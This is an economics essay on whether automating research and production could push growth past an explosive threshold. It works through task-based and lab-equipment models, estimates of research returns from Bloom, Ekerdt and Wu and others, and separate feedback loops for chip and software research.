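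dk/dt = c₁ a^n, with n = 1/β

da/dt = c₂ k^m, with m = λq/ℓ

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Capital now depends only on technology and technology only on capital. The product m × n is λq/(βℓ), which is the gain.

Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that, once a is large, k^(m+1) is roughly proportional to a^(n+1). (The original proof gets the same relation by differentiating da/dt again.) Putting this into the second equation gives, for large a,

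da/dt ≈ C a^η, with η = m(n + 1)/(m + 1)

The time a takes to go from a₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/(C a^η) from a₀ to infinity, which is finite if and only if η > 1. Multiplying out this condition gives mn + m > m + 1, which simplifies to mn > 1. So technology becomes infinite in finite time exactly when the gain exceeds 1.

Depreciation adds the term −ℓδk to the equation for capital. While technology improves slowly, capital has time to settle near the level at which investment only replaces what wears out. Then k is proportional to a^n and da/dt to a^(mn), so growth still accelerates towards infinity if mn is above 1. Once technology improves quickly, investment far exceeds depreciation, which then has little effect. Depreciation can therefore delay the explosion a great deal, but it cannot prevent it or change the threshold.

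The case with three parameters at one half shows how much the lag in capital slows growth. With σ = 1 the gain is 2, and without depreciation the economy approaches a path on which technology is proportional to 1/(t* − t)^4, capital to 1/(t* − t)^6 and output to 1/(t* − t)^7, where t* is the time at which output becomes infinite. Each time the remaining time halves, technology multiplies by 16 and output by 128. If technology is growing by 2% a year on this path, output becomes infinite after 200 years. It would have taken 100 years if capital had always kept pace with output.

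The saving rate s appears only in the constant c₁, so it too affects the date and not the threshold. This assumes that people keep saving a steady share of their income, which Seth Benzell, the other reviewer of Aghion and colleagues, considers poorly grounded. In Benzell's own models, young people save out of their wages for retirement, so automation that shifts income from workers to retired owners of capital can reduce investment. Trammell and Korinek address this kind of concern for an economy in which machines can do all the work. They show that as the return on capital rises, people with standard preferences would not cut their saving fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. Neither argument settles what would happen in a partly automated economy just above the threshold, where a fall in saving could postpone any visible acceleration for a long time.

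### When automation advances over time

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach the same threshold from a different starting point. They rank tasks by complexity, for which they suggest the amount of computing a machine needs to do the task. As technology advances, the level of complexity that machines can handle rises. At any moment machines can do a fraction Φ of the tasks in goods production and a fraction Γ of those in research, and growth becomes infinite in finite time once

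Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1

Korinek and Suh's θ is 1 − β, and they set λ to 1, so this is r × q / ℓ in different notation. Φ and Γ include tasks that machines took over long ago, so they correspond to capital's whole share in each sector, not to f. For the proof, Korinek and Suh assume constant saving, a fixed division of capital between the two sectors and no depreciation. They also assume that workers cannot move between sectors.

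In this version, advances in automation alone can push the economy across the threshold. If machines can do the same fraction p of tasks in both sectors, the gain is r × p / (1 − p), which exceeds 1 when p is above 1/(1 + r). With r = 1, that means half of all tasks. Research may well consist of more complex tasks than goods production, in which case Γ would lag behind Φ. Korinek and Suh stress that this need not prevent an explosion, since a high enough Φ can make up for a low Γ, as long as Γ is positive, and for any finite difficulty of finding ideas. The value of an extra worker in goods production goes to infinity along with output, even as labour's share of income shrinks. Korinek and Suh add that fixed resources would probably hold back both sectors eventually.

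Korinek and Suh assume that automation advances at a given pace, but automation is presumably itself a result of research. In Peretto and Seater's *Factor-Eliminating Technical Change* (2007), firms pay for research that raises capital's exponent, while the technology term A stays constant. If people save enough, labour's exponent shrinks towards zero and growth continues for ever. An economy could therefore approach the threshold partly because its firms fund automation research, and the gain at any one moment would then be lower than the gain the economy was heading towards.

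### Back to research bought with output

If machines do all research and no further goods tasks are automated, q is 1 and ℓ is 1 − α. The gain is then r/(1 − α) and the threshold is r > 1 − α, as in the lab-equipment model.

The two models agree here even though people do 60% of the work in a lab-equipment laboratory when α is 0.4. In the lab-equipment model, better technology increases what each researcher contributes, so research input grows as fast as capital in the long run, as it would if machines did all the work. In Example 3, a researcher's hour contributes the same amount every year. With machines doing 40% of the work in both sectors and r = 0.32, the gain is 0.53 by the lab-equipment method and 0.32 × 0.4/0.6, or 0.21, by the Example 3 method.

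However, the two calculations need different estimates of r. A research budget grows faster than the staff it pays for, because wages rise as technology improves. Economists who measure research input by the budget therefore find that the same technological progress took more input, and they estimate a lower r. An r estimated from the number of researchers, or from spending divided by researchers' wages, fits Example 3. Using it in the lab-equipment condition makes the economy look closer to the threshold than it is.

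## How far the whole economy is from the threshold

The estimate of 0.32 for r comes from US data in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared productivity growth since the 1930s with the research effort behind it. The paper found that a constant number of researchers cannot sustain constant growth, contrary to what many growth models assume. The data also give a value for β, which allows a first estimate of how much automation would take the economy over the threshold.

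### Eight decades of research

The published study uses the same method as the earlier working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), which put β at 3.4 instead of 3.1. The study measures technological progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by increases in capital and labour. Official statisticians count past research as capital, which removes its contribution from total factor productivity, so the study adds it back.

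To measure research, Bloom and colleagues start with US investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, films, books and music. They divide the total by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If those men earn $50,000 on average, a budget of $5 million counts as 100 researchers, even if half of it pays for equipment.

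This "effective number of researchers" rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or by 4.3% a year. Productivity growth fell by a little under half over the same period. Productivity growth per effective researcher therefore fell 41-fold, or by 5.1% a year.

To get from there to β, recall that g_A = R^λ / A^β. The growth rate of g_A is then

λ × g_R − β × g_A

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1. Research input grew by 4.3% a year while g_A fell by 0.8% a year, so β × g_A must be 5.1% (4.3 + 0.8). A β of 3.1 implies average technology growth of about 1.65% a year (5.1/3.1) and an r of 0.32 (1/3.1). The working paper's β of 3.4 would make r 0.29.

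The data leave out foreign research, although American firms use foreign ideas, and innovation that companies don't record as research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, note that some companies with histories of rapid growth, such as Walmart, report no research spending. If unrecorded innovation grew more slowly than recorded research, total research input grew by less than 4.3% a year and r is higher than 0.32. Fast growth in foreign research would lower the estimate of r.

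### How much of research is capital

The gain also depends on q, capital's share in research. In *Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2024) put q at about 0.1 for conventional research, far below the 0.4 usual in goods production. They found that research using deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, is considerably more capital-intensive.

The formula r × q / ℓ treats q as fixed until machines take over new tasks, but in practice q may drift. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) built a series for the US stock of research capital and measured the output of ideas by patent applications from 1968 to 2019. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between research capital and research labour. With an elasticity of 0.75, doubling the equipment per researcher would reduce capital's share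 from 10% to about 8%. Buying more of the existing kinds of equipment would therefore weaken the feedback slightly, whereas machines that can do a researcher's work would strengthen it.

Growiec and colleagues conclude that research capital has become scarce, not that ideas have become harder to find. If so, cheap computing could help research more than a β of 3.1 implies. But their result can't replace that estimate of β, because they measure research output by patent applications instead of productivity growth. If each patent adds less than the last, productivity growth could slow even while the number of applications holds steady.

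### The distance

With r = 0.32, q = 0.1 and a labour share of 0.6, the gain today is 0.32 × 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.05, so only a twentieth of any initial rise in growth returns after one pass through the loop. The table shows how automation would change the gain. The first two columns give the share of labour's present tasks that machines take over, and the last gives long-run growth in output per person if the population grows by 1% a year.

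| Research tasks automated | Goods tasks automated | q | ℓ | Gain | Growth per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 50% | None | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.8% |
| All | None | 1 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.1% |
| All | 25% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 2.5% |
| All | 47% | 1 | 0.32 | 1.0 | Threshold |
| 64% | 64% | 0.68 | 0.22 | 1.0 | Threshold |
| None | 95% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.0 | Threshold |

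Automating all research multiplies the gain by ten, but that is still only about half of what explosive growth requires. To reach the threshold, machines would also have to take over 47% of the work people do to produce goods and services, measured by share of the wage bill. If automation advances equally in research and production, the economy reaches the threshold when 64% of tasks are automated, or 65% if laboratories start with no equipment. An economy that automated no research could still reach the threshold, but only by automating almost everything else.

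These conditions are demanding, though well short of full automation. They also depend on three numbers, some of which economists know much more confidently than others.

| Assumption | r | Gain with all research automated | Goods tasks also needed | Tasks needed if equal in both sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.32 | 0.53 | 47% | 64% |
| λ = 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 49% | 65% |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 53% | 67% |
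| Labour share 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 36% | 59% |
| Labour share 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 54% | 68% |
| r halved | 0.16 | 0.27 | 73% | 78% |
| r doubled | 0.64 | 1.1 | None | 46% |

Changing λ has little effect on the ratio r = λ/β, because the estimate of β changes with it. If researchers duplicate one another's work, the 23-fold rise in their number added less to research than it seems, so ideas getting harder to find explains less of the slowdown in productivity per researcher. At λ = 0.75, β falls from 3.1 to 2.4 and r hardly moves. Lowering λ to 0.75 but keeping β at 3.1 would wrongly give an r of 0.24. Bloom and colleagues chose λ = 1 partly because economists do not agree on any other value, but they also report results for 0.75.

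The labour share matters more, but economists can measure it fairly well, whereas estimates of r vary by much more than a factor of two between reasonable methods.

### Dividing by wages or by prices

An estimate of r that divides research spending by wages is too high for the lab-equipment model, where research input is spending divided by a price index for output. The size of the error depends on how much faster wages have risen than prices.

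Bloom and colleagues have a good reason to divide research spending by wages even in that model, because they want to test whether a constant population can sustain constant growth. In the lab-equipment version of such an economy, real research spending rises with wages while the growth rate of technology stays the same. Dividing by prices would therefore show research productivity falling even though growth was constant. The test requires a measure that stays constant in this case, which dividing by wages provides.

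Putting r into the lab-equipment condition is a different use of the data. Suppose real wages grew by about 2% a year, in line with output per person. Research input at output prices then grew by 6.3% a year instead of 4.3%, and rose roughly 100-fold instead of 23-fold. The same slowdown in productivity growth now gives

β = (6.3 + 0.8) / 1.65 ≈ 4.3

so r is 0.23. The gain in the lab-equipment model is 0.23/0.6, or 0.39, and not the 0.53 that comes from using 0.32.

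A strict version of the model leads to a neater result. If capital keeps pace with output, real wages grow at g_A/(1 − α), which is 2.75% a year here. The two estimates of r are then related by

1/r (prices) = 1/r (wages) + 1/(1 − α)

With the usual numbers, r at output prices is 1/(3.1 + 1.67), or 0.21, and the gain falls to 0.35. Multiplying the equation through by 1 − α shows that if g is the gain calculated with the wage-based r, the correct lab-equipment gain is g/(1 + g), which is below 1 for every positive g. So a lab-equipment economy is below its threshold whenever growth per wage-adjusted researcher falls as technology advances. Bloom and colleagues' test of constant research productivity was also, in effect, a test of whether the historical economy had reached a gain of 1.

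For the task-based model, wages are nearly the right divisor for research spending. If equipment accounts for a tenth of research costs, the index should be nine tenths wages and one tenth equipment prices. Assuming equipment prices follow the general price level, research input grew by about 4.5% a year, which lowers r only from 0.32 to 0.31. The baseline table therefore needs no change, provided that an hour of a researcher's time contributes as much to research now as it did in the 1930s.

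That proviso is hard to check because the spending data fit two accounts equally well. Researchers' hours may be as productive as they always were, in which case β is 3.1, or better tools may have made each hour far more productive, in which case β is above 4. Growiec and colleagues found that the productivity of research labour rose by about 1% a year, which is between the two accounts. Adding that 1% to the growth of research input would make r about 0.27.

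One of the thresholds doesn't depend on the answer. In a lab-equipment economy, where research uses the same methods as the rest of production, automation spreads through both together and the gain is r/ℓ. With r at 0.21, the gain reaches 1 once machines have taken over 65% of labour's tasks. The task-based model gives the same 65% if laboratories start without equipment, because the lower r exactly offsets the stronger feedback from output to research. The effect of automating research alone does depend on the answer. Such automation raises the gain from 0.05 to 0.53 in the task-based model but leaves it at 0.35 in the lab-equipment model.

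### If researchers have become less able

The number of researchers has grown much faster than the population. If the most talented people went into research first, the average researcher is now less able, and some of the fall in research productivity is due to this rather than to ideas getting harder to find.

Bloom and colleagues expected their method to account for less able researchers, because they earn less and so add less to research spending. Ekerdt and Wu argue that dividing by an average wage undoes this correction. For example, a profession might start with ten researchers who each earn $100,000, then double to 20 while average ability falls by a quarter. If pay per unit of ability stays the same, total spending rises to $1.5 million and the average salary falls to $75,000. Dividing spending by the average salary gives 20 researchers, but their combined ability equals that of only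 15 of the original researchers. The right divisor is the price of a fixed amount of ability, $100,000 in this example, but no statistical agency publishes that price.

To estimate how far ability has fallen, Ekerdt and Wu built a model in which people choose whether to go to college and then whether to become researchers. College graduates made up about 10% of US workers in 1960 and 37% in 2017. Over the same period the spread of earnings among graduates widened, as it would if colleges had started to admit people of more varied ability. In surveys that followed the same graduates over time, people who left research had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are less able than average.

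Average researcher ability fell by an estimated 49% between 1960 and 2017, or 1.2% a year compounded. Nearly all of the fall comes from the expansion of college education. A smaller share of graduates now go into research, which by itself slightly raised the average. Using productivity growth of 1.5% a year and growth in the number of researchers of 2.6%, Ekerdt and Wu find that β is 1.72 without the correction for ability and 0.93 with it. With λ = 1, the correction raises r from 0.58 to 1.08.

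This would change the answer for the whole economy. At r = 1.08, automating all research gives a gain of 1.8, and automating about half of it is enough to reach the threshold without any further automation of goods production. The higher figure is arguably the right one for machine research, because copies of an AI system are equally able no matter how many there are.

The correction makes the strong assumption that the entire increase in earnings inequality among graduates reflects differences in ability. New technology and changes in pay setting could also have increased this inequality. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge this, and note that their model implies about the same effect on graduates' pay advantage (32%) as an independent study found (30%).

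The appendix to the journal version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026), contains more direct evidence. Scientists and engineers in a US survey that began in 1997 had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test than those in a similar survey from 1979, while other workers' scores did not change in this way. After adjusting for the year of the patent, inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who got theirs in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu say this may just be because newer inventors have less experience or more to learn. Average ability seems likely to have fallen substantially, but 49% is only one model's estimate of the fall.

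Most of the gap between 0.32 and 1.08 is unrelated to ability. Ekerdt and Wu's r is 0.58 even before the correction, because they count people since 1960 instead of dividing spending since the 1930s by wages. Subtracting 1.2% a year from Bloom and colleagues' research input raises r only to 0.42. The gain with all research automated would then be 0.70, and the economy would still need to automate 30% of labour's goods tasks.

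### The search and the searchers

A parameter estimated from human research reflects both features of the search for ideas, which would also apply to machines, and features of human researchers, which might not.

Duplicated work and falling researcher ability can both lower estimates of λ, because each makes doubling the number of researchers less than double the flow of ideas. Ekerdt and Wu separate the two by noting that average ability depends on the share of the workforce in research, while duplication depends on the number of researchers. When the share stops rising, average ability stops falling, but duplication keeps getting worse as the population grows. Machine researchers would escape the decline in ability, but two teams of them racing for the same patent would still waste effort, as teams of people do. They might duplicate more than people do if copies of one system tend to have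 the same ideas, or less if they coordinate better.

The same ambiguity affects β, since the growing amount that a researcher has to learn would slow machines less than people. Bloom and colleagues cite evidence of this growth from Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors now work in larger teams and are older when they first patent. An r of 0.32 may therefore be too low for machine research, though nobody has measured how much of β is specific to human researchers.

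Some economists deny that ideas are getting harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) reviews several estimates of φ, which is 1 − β. James Ang and Jakob Madsen used data on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010 and estimated φ at 0.98, so β is almost zero. They explain steady growth by arguing that a larger economy spreads its research over more kinds of products. Anne Marie Knott and Leo Klüppel estimate φ at between 1.02 and 1.24, which would make β negative. They blame the decline in research productivity on poor organisation, including too much research relative to development.

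If β were that low, output-funded machine research would make growth explode at almost any labour share. The argument from product variety also requires that the number of products grow more slowly than machine research. Bloom and colleagues cite evidence that the number of products has grown in line with population. Machines could multiply without population growth, and research per product would then rise.

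But the argument also implies that research productivity has held up within individual product lines. Bloom and colleagues measured it for chips, crops, medicine and individual firms, and found declines almost everywhere, including in more than 85% of the firms in their sample. This makes a β close to zero hard to defend as a description of the past.

### Growth has not been balanced

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research input, but this works only if technology grows at a constant rate. For Bloom and colleagues' data, this method gives 1.65/4.3, or 0.38, instead of 0.32, because productivity growth slowed. Ekerdt and Wu use the same method. If productivity growth also slowed by 0.8% a year in the period they study, β after the correction for ability would be about 1.5 and r about 0.68.

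The result also depends on their figure for growth in the number of researchers. They use 2.6% a year but also report a sixfold increase between 1960 and 2017, or 3.1% a year. With the higher rate and the slowdown, r would be about 0.55, and automating all research would leave the economy just below the threshold instead of above it.

| Research input (λ = 1) | Period | r | Gain with all research automated |
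|---|---|---|---|
| Spending at output prices | 1930s–2000s | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Spending divided by graduates' earnings | 1930s–2000s | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| The same, less falling ability | 1930s–2000s | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Number of researchers | 1960–2017 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Number of researchers, less falling ability, with slowing growth | 1960–2017 | 0.68 | 1.1 |
| Number of researchers, less falling ability | 1960–2017 | 1.08 | 1.8 |

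The choice of period can matter as much as the choice of input. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' data fell only 1.7-fold, or by a little under 3% a year. If technology grew by about 1.5% a year in those decades, β was about 1.8 and r was nearly 0.6. Two decades that include the productivity boom of the late 1990s are a poor basis for estimating a long-run parameter, but they show how much the long-run estimate depends on assuming that β has been constant since the 1930s.

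Delays between research and its effects are less of a worry. If discoveries take ten years to raise productivity, productivity today depends on the research input of ten years ago. But if that input has grown steadily, it was growing at about the same rate then as now.

A rising research effort also explains why the long-run growth rates in the distance table are so far below the 2% a year that Americans are used to. Almeida and colleagues cite Charles Jones's calculation that population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of that 2%. The rest came from better education, better allocation of resources and a growing share of effort devoted to research, none of which can increase for ever. So growth would slow without AI, and some of the benefit of automated research would go towards replacing these sources as they run out.

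### A sceptical calibration

Almeida and colleagues start from this prospect of stagnation and ask whether AI could prevent it. They simulated three models of AI in research using US data. In the first, AI makes each researcher more productive, and growth can explode only if the population grows. In the second, AI adds to the effective number of researchers, and growth can explode, collapse or settle down depending on how hard ideas are to find. In the third, AI helps researchers build on existing knowledge, and any burst of very fast growth is brief. They conclude that an explosion, by which they mean growth of 30% a year or more, would need "very specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameter values".

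For research alone, their conclusion agrees with the baseline calculation, in which fully automating research gives a gain of 0.53. Their conclusion is less secure at the higher values of r, and the low or negative values of β in their own literature review would support the opposite conclusion.

They also leave out further automation of goods production. One reason is the argument by Aghion and colleagues that tasks that are hard to automate could come to dominate the economy. The other is the claim that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, "still only exists in the realms of science fiction". The simulations do not test this premise, which is less plausible now than it was in January 2024. Leaving out this automation also excludes the cases in which the threshold is easiest to reach, where machines take over part of goods production as well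 as research.

A more recent calibration by Davidson and colleagues reaches the opposite conclusion with much less automation. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Their model treats sectors separately, and ideas are harder to find in some sectors than in others. Bloom and colleagues' working paper estimates β at 3.4 for the whole economy but only 0.2 for computer chips.

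## Software and chip research: separate returns that add up

Chips and software deserve separate treatment from other technologies because AI systems run on them. When either improves, the same budget buys more machine work in research and everywhere else.

### A condition for four sectors

Davidson and colleagues define AI labour as hardware multiplied by software quality. If better software halves the computing a task requires, the same chips do twice as much work, just as twice as many chips would. Hardware in turn depends on how much people spend on chips and on how much computing power each dollar buys. Let g be the growth rate of AI labour, g_S that of software quality and g_H that of computing power per dollar. If spending on chips keeps pace with output, then

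g = g_S + g_H + g_Y

In each sector, machines do a fraction f of the tasks that people used to do. With a constant human workforce and an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, the sector's labour input grows at f × g. The three kinds of research therefore produce

g_S = r_S f_S g

g_H = r_H f_H g

g_A = r_A f_A g

where A now stands for general technology. Output grows as it does in the lab-equipment model, except that AI labour takes the place of population growth:

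g_Y = g_A / (1 − α) + f_Y g

Adding up the sources of growth in AI labour and dividing by g gives the gain, and growth explodes if

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A / (1 − α) > 1

The goods term contains no r because doubling both labour and capital doubles the output of goods, including chips. If chips and software never improved, the two middle terms would disappear. Machines would then have to take over 65% of tasks in both goods production and general research, the same figure as in the task-based model when laboratories start without equipment.

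### Two weak loops can make a strong one

Suppose machines do all software and chip research, spending on chips is constant, and r_S and r_H are both 0.6. If only software could improve, an outside boost that doubled AI labour would lead to another 0.6 of a doubling, then 0.36, then 0.22, and so on. AI labour would level off 2.5 doublings above where it started, including the original boost.

If chips can improve as well, the same boost raises software and chip quality by 0.6 of a doubling each. AI labour therefore rises by 1.2 doublings, which leads to 1.44 more, and so on. Ideas are as hard to find as before in both fields, but researchers in each field now also benefit from progress in the other.

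The returns add up because both technologies increase the same supply of labour, which works in both fields. They would not add up if software helped only chip research and chips helped only software research. A doubling of software quality would then improve chips by 0.6 of a doubling, which would improve software by only 0.36 of a doubling. For any network of technologies, the gain is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix whose entries are how strongly growth in each technology raises growth in every other.

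### Thresholds and a six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues set r_S at about 1, r_H at about 5 and r_A at 0.32. With α at 0.4, the last term of the condition is 0.53 × f_A, and the gain is

f_Y + f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A

If automation advances equally in all four sectors, growth explodes once machines do 13% of the tasks. Without any automation elsewhere, automating 17% of software and chip research is enough, as is automating 20% of chip research alone. Software research alone would have to be about 100% automated. The 13% threshold is far below the 64% in the whole-economy estimate, largely because f_H has a coefficient of 5.

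In the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years, software research is fully automated and 5% of tasks are automated elsewhere. Software contributes 1 to the gain, chips 0.25, goods 0.05 and general research 0.03, for a total of 1.33. Software alone is already at the threshold of 1, so even slight automation in the other sectors pushes the economy past it. But if r_S were below 0.67, the gain would be less than 1 and there would be no singularity.

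The date is less certain than the threshold because Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation to recent trends in AI progress, which result in large part from investment growth that cannot continue at the same pace. In the data Ho and Whitfill (2025) use in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, OpenAI's annual spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022. Six years at that rate would multiply spending by about 2,400.

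The condition also ignores delays, which would postpone an explosion driven by chips more than one driven by software. Training a leading AI model takes about three months, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A better chip design takes months to go into production, and factories then need many more months to make enough of the new chips to matter. New factories take years to build.

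In this model, a singularity could also improve software and chips enormously for some time before output rose dramatically, unless automation spread to more of the economy in the meantime. If machines do only 5% of goods tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises the labour input to goods production by 41% and output by about 23%, not counting the gains from extra capital and better general technology.

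### Can chips keep improving as they have?

The chip estimate uses data from Bloom and colleagues, who found that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, while research effort rose 18-fold. Over 43 years, density doubled about 21 times and research effort just over four times, which gives an r of roughly 5. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) also gives an r of about 5, using computing power per dollar instead of density.

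Forethought adjusts this figure of 5 several times. It covers all research inputs, including equipment, so if human thinking accounts for 60% of them, the return on thinking alone is about 3. Better chips can also be used to train more capable AI as well as run more copies of it, which might roughly double r to about 6. Forethought then lowers r to perhaps 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and lowers it again because experts believe that current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. It concludes that r_H is still comfortably above 1, and estimates a roughly 65% chance that automated chip research could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The upward adjustment is the most speculative, since nobody has measured how much a more capable AI researcher is worth compared with a larger number of less capable ones.

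Lower values of r_H raise the thresholds considerably, as the next table shows. The other parameters are unchanged.

| r_H | Equal automation in all four sectors | Software and chip research only | Chip research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |

Explosive growth from automated chip research alone is the most sensitive to the estimate. Equal automation across the economy is much less sensitive, and its threshold would be 39% even if chips stopped improving. In the six-year simulation, lowering r_H from 5 to 1 reduces the gain from 1.33 to 1.13. Growth would still explode eventually, but it would accelerate more slowly.

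An r_H of 5 probably cannot last long. Forethought estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold (6.6 doublings) within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold (20 doublings) if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires for ordinary, irreversible computation. At five doublings of quality per doubling of research, a 2.5-fold increase in research input would exhaust the gains available in the current paradigm, and a 16-fold increase would take chips to Landauer's limit. Past gains totaled 21 doublings, slightly more than Forethought thinks are left.

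Even so, the remaining improvements could matter a great deal. When machines do 13% of the tasks in every sector, chip research would rise only 2.5-fold while AI labour multiplied about a thousandfold. An r_H of 5 might therefore be reasonable for the early part of an acceleration. But it is a poor guide to whether growth would keep accelerating afterwards, when the condition would depend mainly on software and on the automation of goods production.

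### Software research with hardware held fixed

Software could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. If software research is fully automated, research input is then proportional to software quality, so k = 1 in the exponent x = kλ − β, which determines the shape of growth. Progress therefore accelerates if λ exceeds β, that is, if r_S is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) derive this condition for two kinds of progress in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* If software needs less compute to run, the same hardware supports proportionally more automated researchers. If it needs less compute to train, developers can train more capable systems instead. In the second case, they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in training efficiency, which they acknowledge is questionable.

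Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the loop with a toy model. A fixed stock of hardware runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. The outcome depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

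| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed if ideas quickly get harder | Months | Papers needed if ideas slowly get harder | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In both cases new ideas get harder to find. When each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, r_S is 0.63, and progress slows because the number of researchers only doubles. When each doubling requires 1.5 times as many papers, r_S is 1.7, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and progress in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

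Progress below the threshold could still be fast for a while, because automation would bring a one-off increase in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate how large this increase could be from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. If expert-level AI needed the same amount for a day's work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

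Eth and Davidson suggest that such an increase might shorten the doubling time of software from about six months to one or two. If the doubling time started at one month and r_S were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. If r_S were 3, each doubling would take only 63% as long as the last, and the software level in the model would become infinite in under three months. A large jump in AI progress after automation would therefore be only weak evidence that r_S is above 1. It would be more informative to see whether later doublings became shorter or longer.

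### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers estimate r_S much as they estimate r for the whole economy, but they usually measure progress by the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has supplied many of the estimates. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used data on chess programs, where programmers can measure improvement by playing a new version against the old one. They found an r_S of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the value is probably below 1. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch's estimates of 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, but consider both less relevant to frontier AI than Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition.

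Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers to measure research effort in three areas of AI. Their central estimates of r_S are all above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. Paper counts are an imperfect measure because ideas move between fields. For example, modern language models use residual connections, an innovation inspired by computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out vision research. The true r_S is higher than the estimate if effort in the omitted fields grew more slowly than the effort counted, and lower if it grew faster.

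Most of these estimates concern the computing needed to train AI, but the number of automated researchers depends on the computing needed to run it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, relies mainly on estimates for running AI. Its main source measures how fast the computing needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen, which implies that efficiency rises about 3.2-fold a year. Because this figure comes from a small set of models over a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on training, which lowers it to 2.5-fold. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown by about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives an r_S of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

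| Evidence | Central r_S | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (Ho and Whitfill) | About 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly running costs (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Ho and Whitfill's ranges contain 90% of the probability, and the others contain 95%. An r_S of about 1, as Davidson and colleagues assume, fits this evidence reasonably well, but so would 0.7 or 1.5. In Tadepalli's simulations, r_S exceeds 1 in 56% of draws. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency has been improving. Existing estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten.

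The uncertainty also affects how much automation the software loop needs. With hardware fixed and other sectors left out, the condition is f_S × r_S > 1. Machines would have to do 93% of software research tasks if r_S is 1.07, but only 53% if it is 1.89.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how fast progress would accelerate. Across the three areas, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

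The λ of 1.40 used in this calculation is hard to accept, because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6, when duplicated work should keep that multiple at 2 or below. The data determine the ratio of λ to β better than they determine either parameter alone. If λ is 1 and the ratio is unchanged, β is 0.72 and the tenfold acceleration takes nearly two years. A lower λ would delay it further.

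Other problems could bias estimates of r_S in either direction. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, and Chan and colleagues note that some software improvements work much better at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when developers train it with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains otherwise. With hardware fixed, researchers might find fewer improvements of this kind. On the other hand, most estimates omit progress made after a model's initial training, such as better ways of using tools, as well as abilities that earlier systems lacked entirely.

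### Experiments need computing too

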